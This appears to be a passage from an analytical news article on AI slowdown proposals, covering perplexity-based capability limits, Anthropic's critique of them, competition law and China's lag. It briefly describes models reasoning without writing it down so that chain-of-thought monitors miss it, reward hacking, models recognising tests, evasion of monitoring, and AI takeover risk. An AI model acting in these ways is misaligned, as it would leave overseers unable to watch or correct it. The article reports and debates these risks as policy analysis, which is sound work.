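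Its comparison of Amodei's essay with a draft bill is more troubling. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting the bill in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. The November essay is much stricter than the draft. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may ask for more in public than it does in private. Amodei has so far named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

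### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became intelligent enough.

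OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics had a perplexity of about 2.14 on OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 2.0, which corresponds to a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He suggests that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a definite safety milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In that method, people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it becomes less reliable as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

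A limit on perplexity has one large advantage over a limit on computing. If AI helps researchers train equally good models with fewer chips, capabilities can keep rising under a fixed limit on computing, but improvements in pretraining will still lower perplexity. Perplexity is also measured on the model itself, so the limit applies whether people or AI did the research.

The number is hard to compare across companies, however, because each cuts text into tokens in its own way. Microsoft was able to report a directly comparable loss of 0.819 for one of its models only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use its test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte instead:

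$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b\ln 2}$$

Here *L* is the loss per token and *b* is the average number of bytes in a token. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 with tokens that average four bytes. If the developer switched to five-byte tokens and the model predicted the text equally well, its loss would be 0.875, and it would appear to be safely short of a limit set at 0.70. Its bits per byte would be about 0.25 in both cases.

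Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but he doesn't think loss is enough to set a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures he uses, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
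|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also warns that developers would learn to game the number once it restricted them. Companies that cheat on a benchmark usually try to make a model look better, but here they would want it to look worse. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In support, he cites Anthropic's automated tests, in which larger pretrained models tend to show less misalignment. The misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 2.67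 for the much larger Fable 5.2. He adds that models increasingly recognise tests, so some of that improvement may not be real.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, so he and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give that measure. Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks of finished models, tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before internal use. That mixture would be harder to game, but it would give companies more to argue about. Pachocki would presumably reply that benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, while developers have used perplexity since before GPT-2.

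In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian researcher on online learning, calls OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does lack a numerical limit, a date and anyone to enforce it. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would be an obvious first limit, but he offers it as a forecast, and OpenAI has not promised to stop there.

### Competition law and China

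American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to train more slowly might count as doing so. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A waiting period imposed by Congress would avoid the problem. But laws take time, so he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under OpenAI's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That may be legally safer than signing a joint agreement, though a court might still ask how the companies all arrived at the same limits.

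Securities law was less of an obstacle than Mowshowitz had feared. He thought Anthropic might not be able to publish its training loss figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ended. Kaplan published the loss curve on 4 December.

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and ChinaTalk adds two months because American companies keep their best models private for longer. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output.

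If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A limit on American computing would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it. This argument is weaker if American companies block distillation. Anthropic reports that early evidence shows a drop of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers collect. If Chinese developers can't copy American models, they will be further behind, but an American delay will also slow them less.

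Whether the lead is long enough depends on how the time would be used. The 60- to 90-day wait would postpone automated research by about two months and most white-collar automation by up to five, which fits within a lead of seven to nine months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which Gould and Bostock say his proposals would not provide. Lifland thinks even that would not be enough, because he expects the science of alignment to need many years. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that they are serious, while their government tries to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

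Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, also wants to slow down before a crisis. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and rules they need to slow down more sharply later. Christiano was speaking for himself, but few other advocates of slowing down are as close to the power to halt a leading developer's release.

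A joint pause with China would have to depend on inspection, because neither government would trust the other's word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research but still allow today's safe uses of AI, and verification is central to their plan. The AI Futures Project's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a pause of a couple of years with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor's *View* compared the proposal to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would fall far short of letting the two countries inspect each other's data centres.
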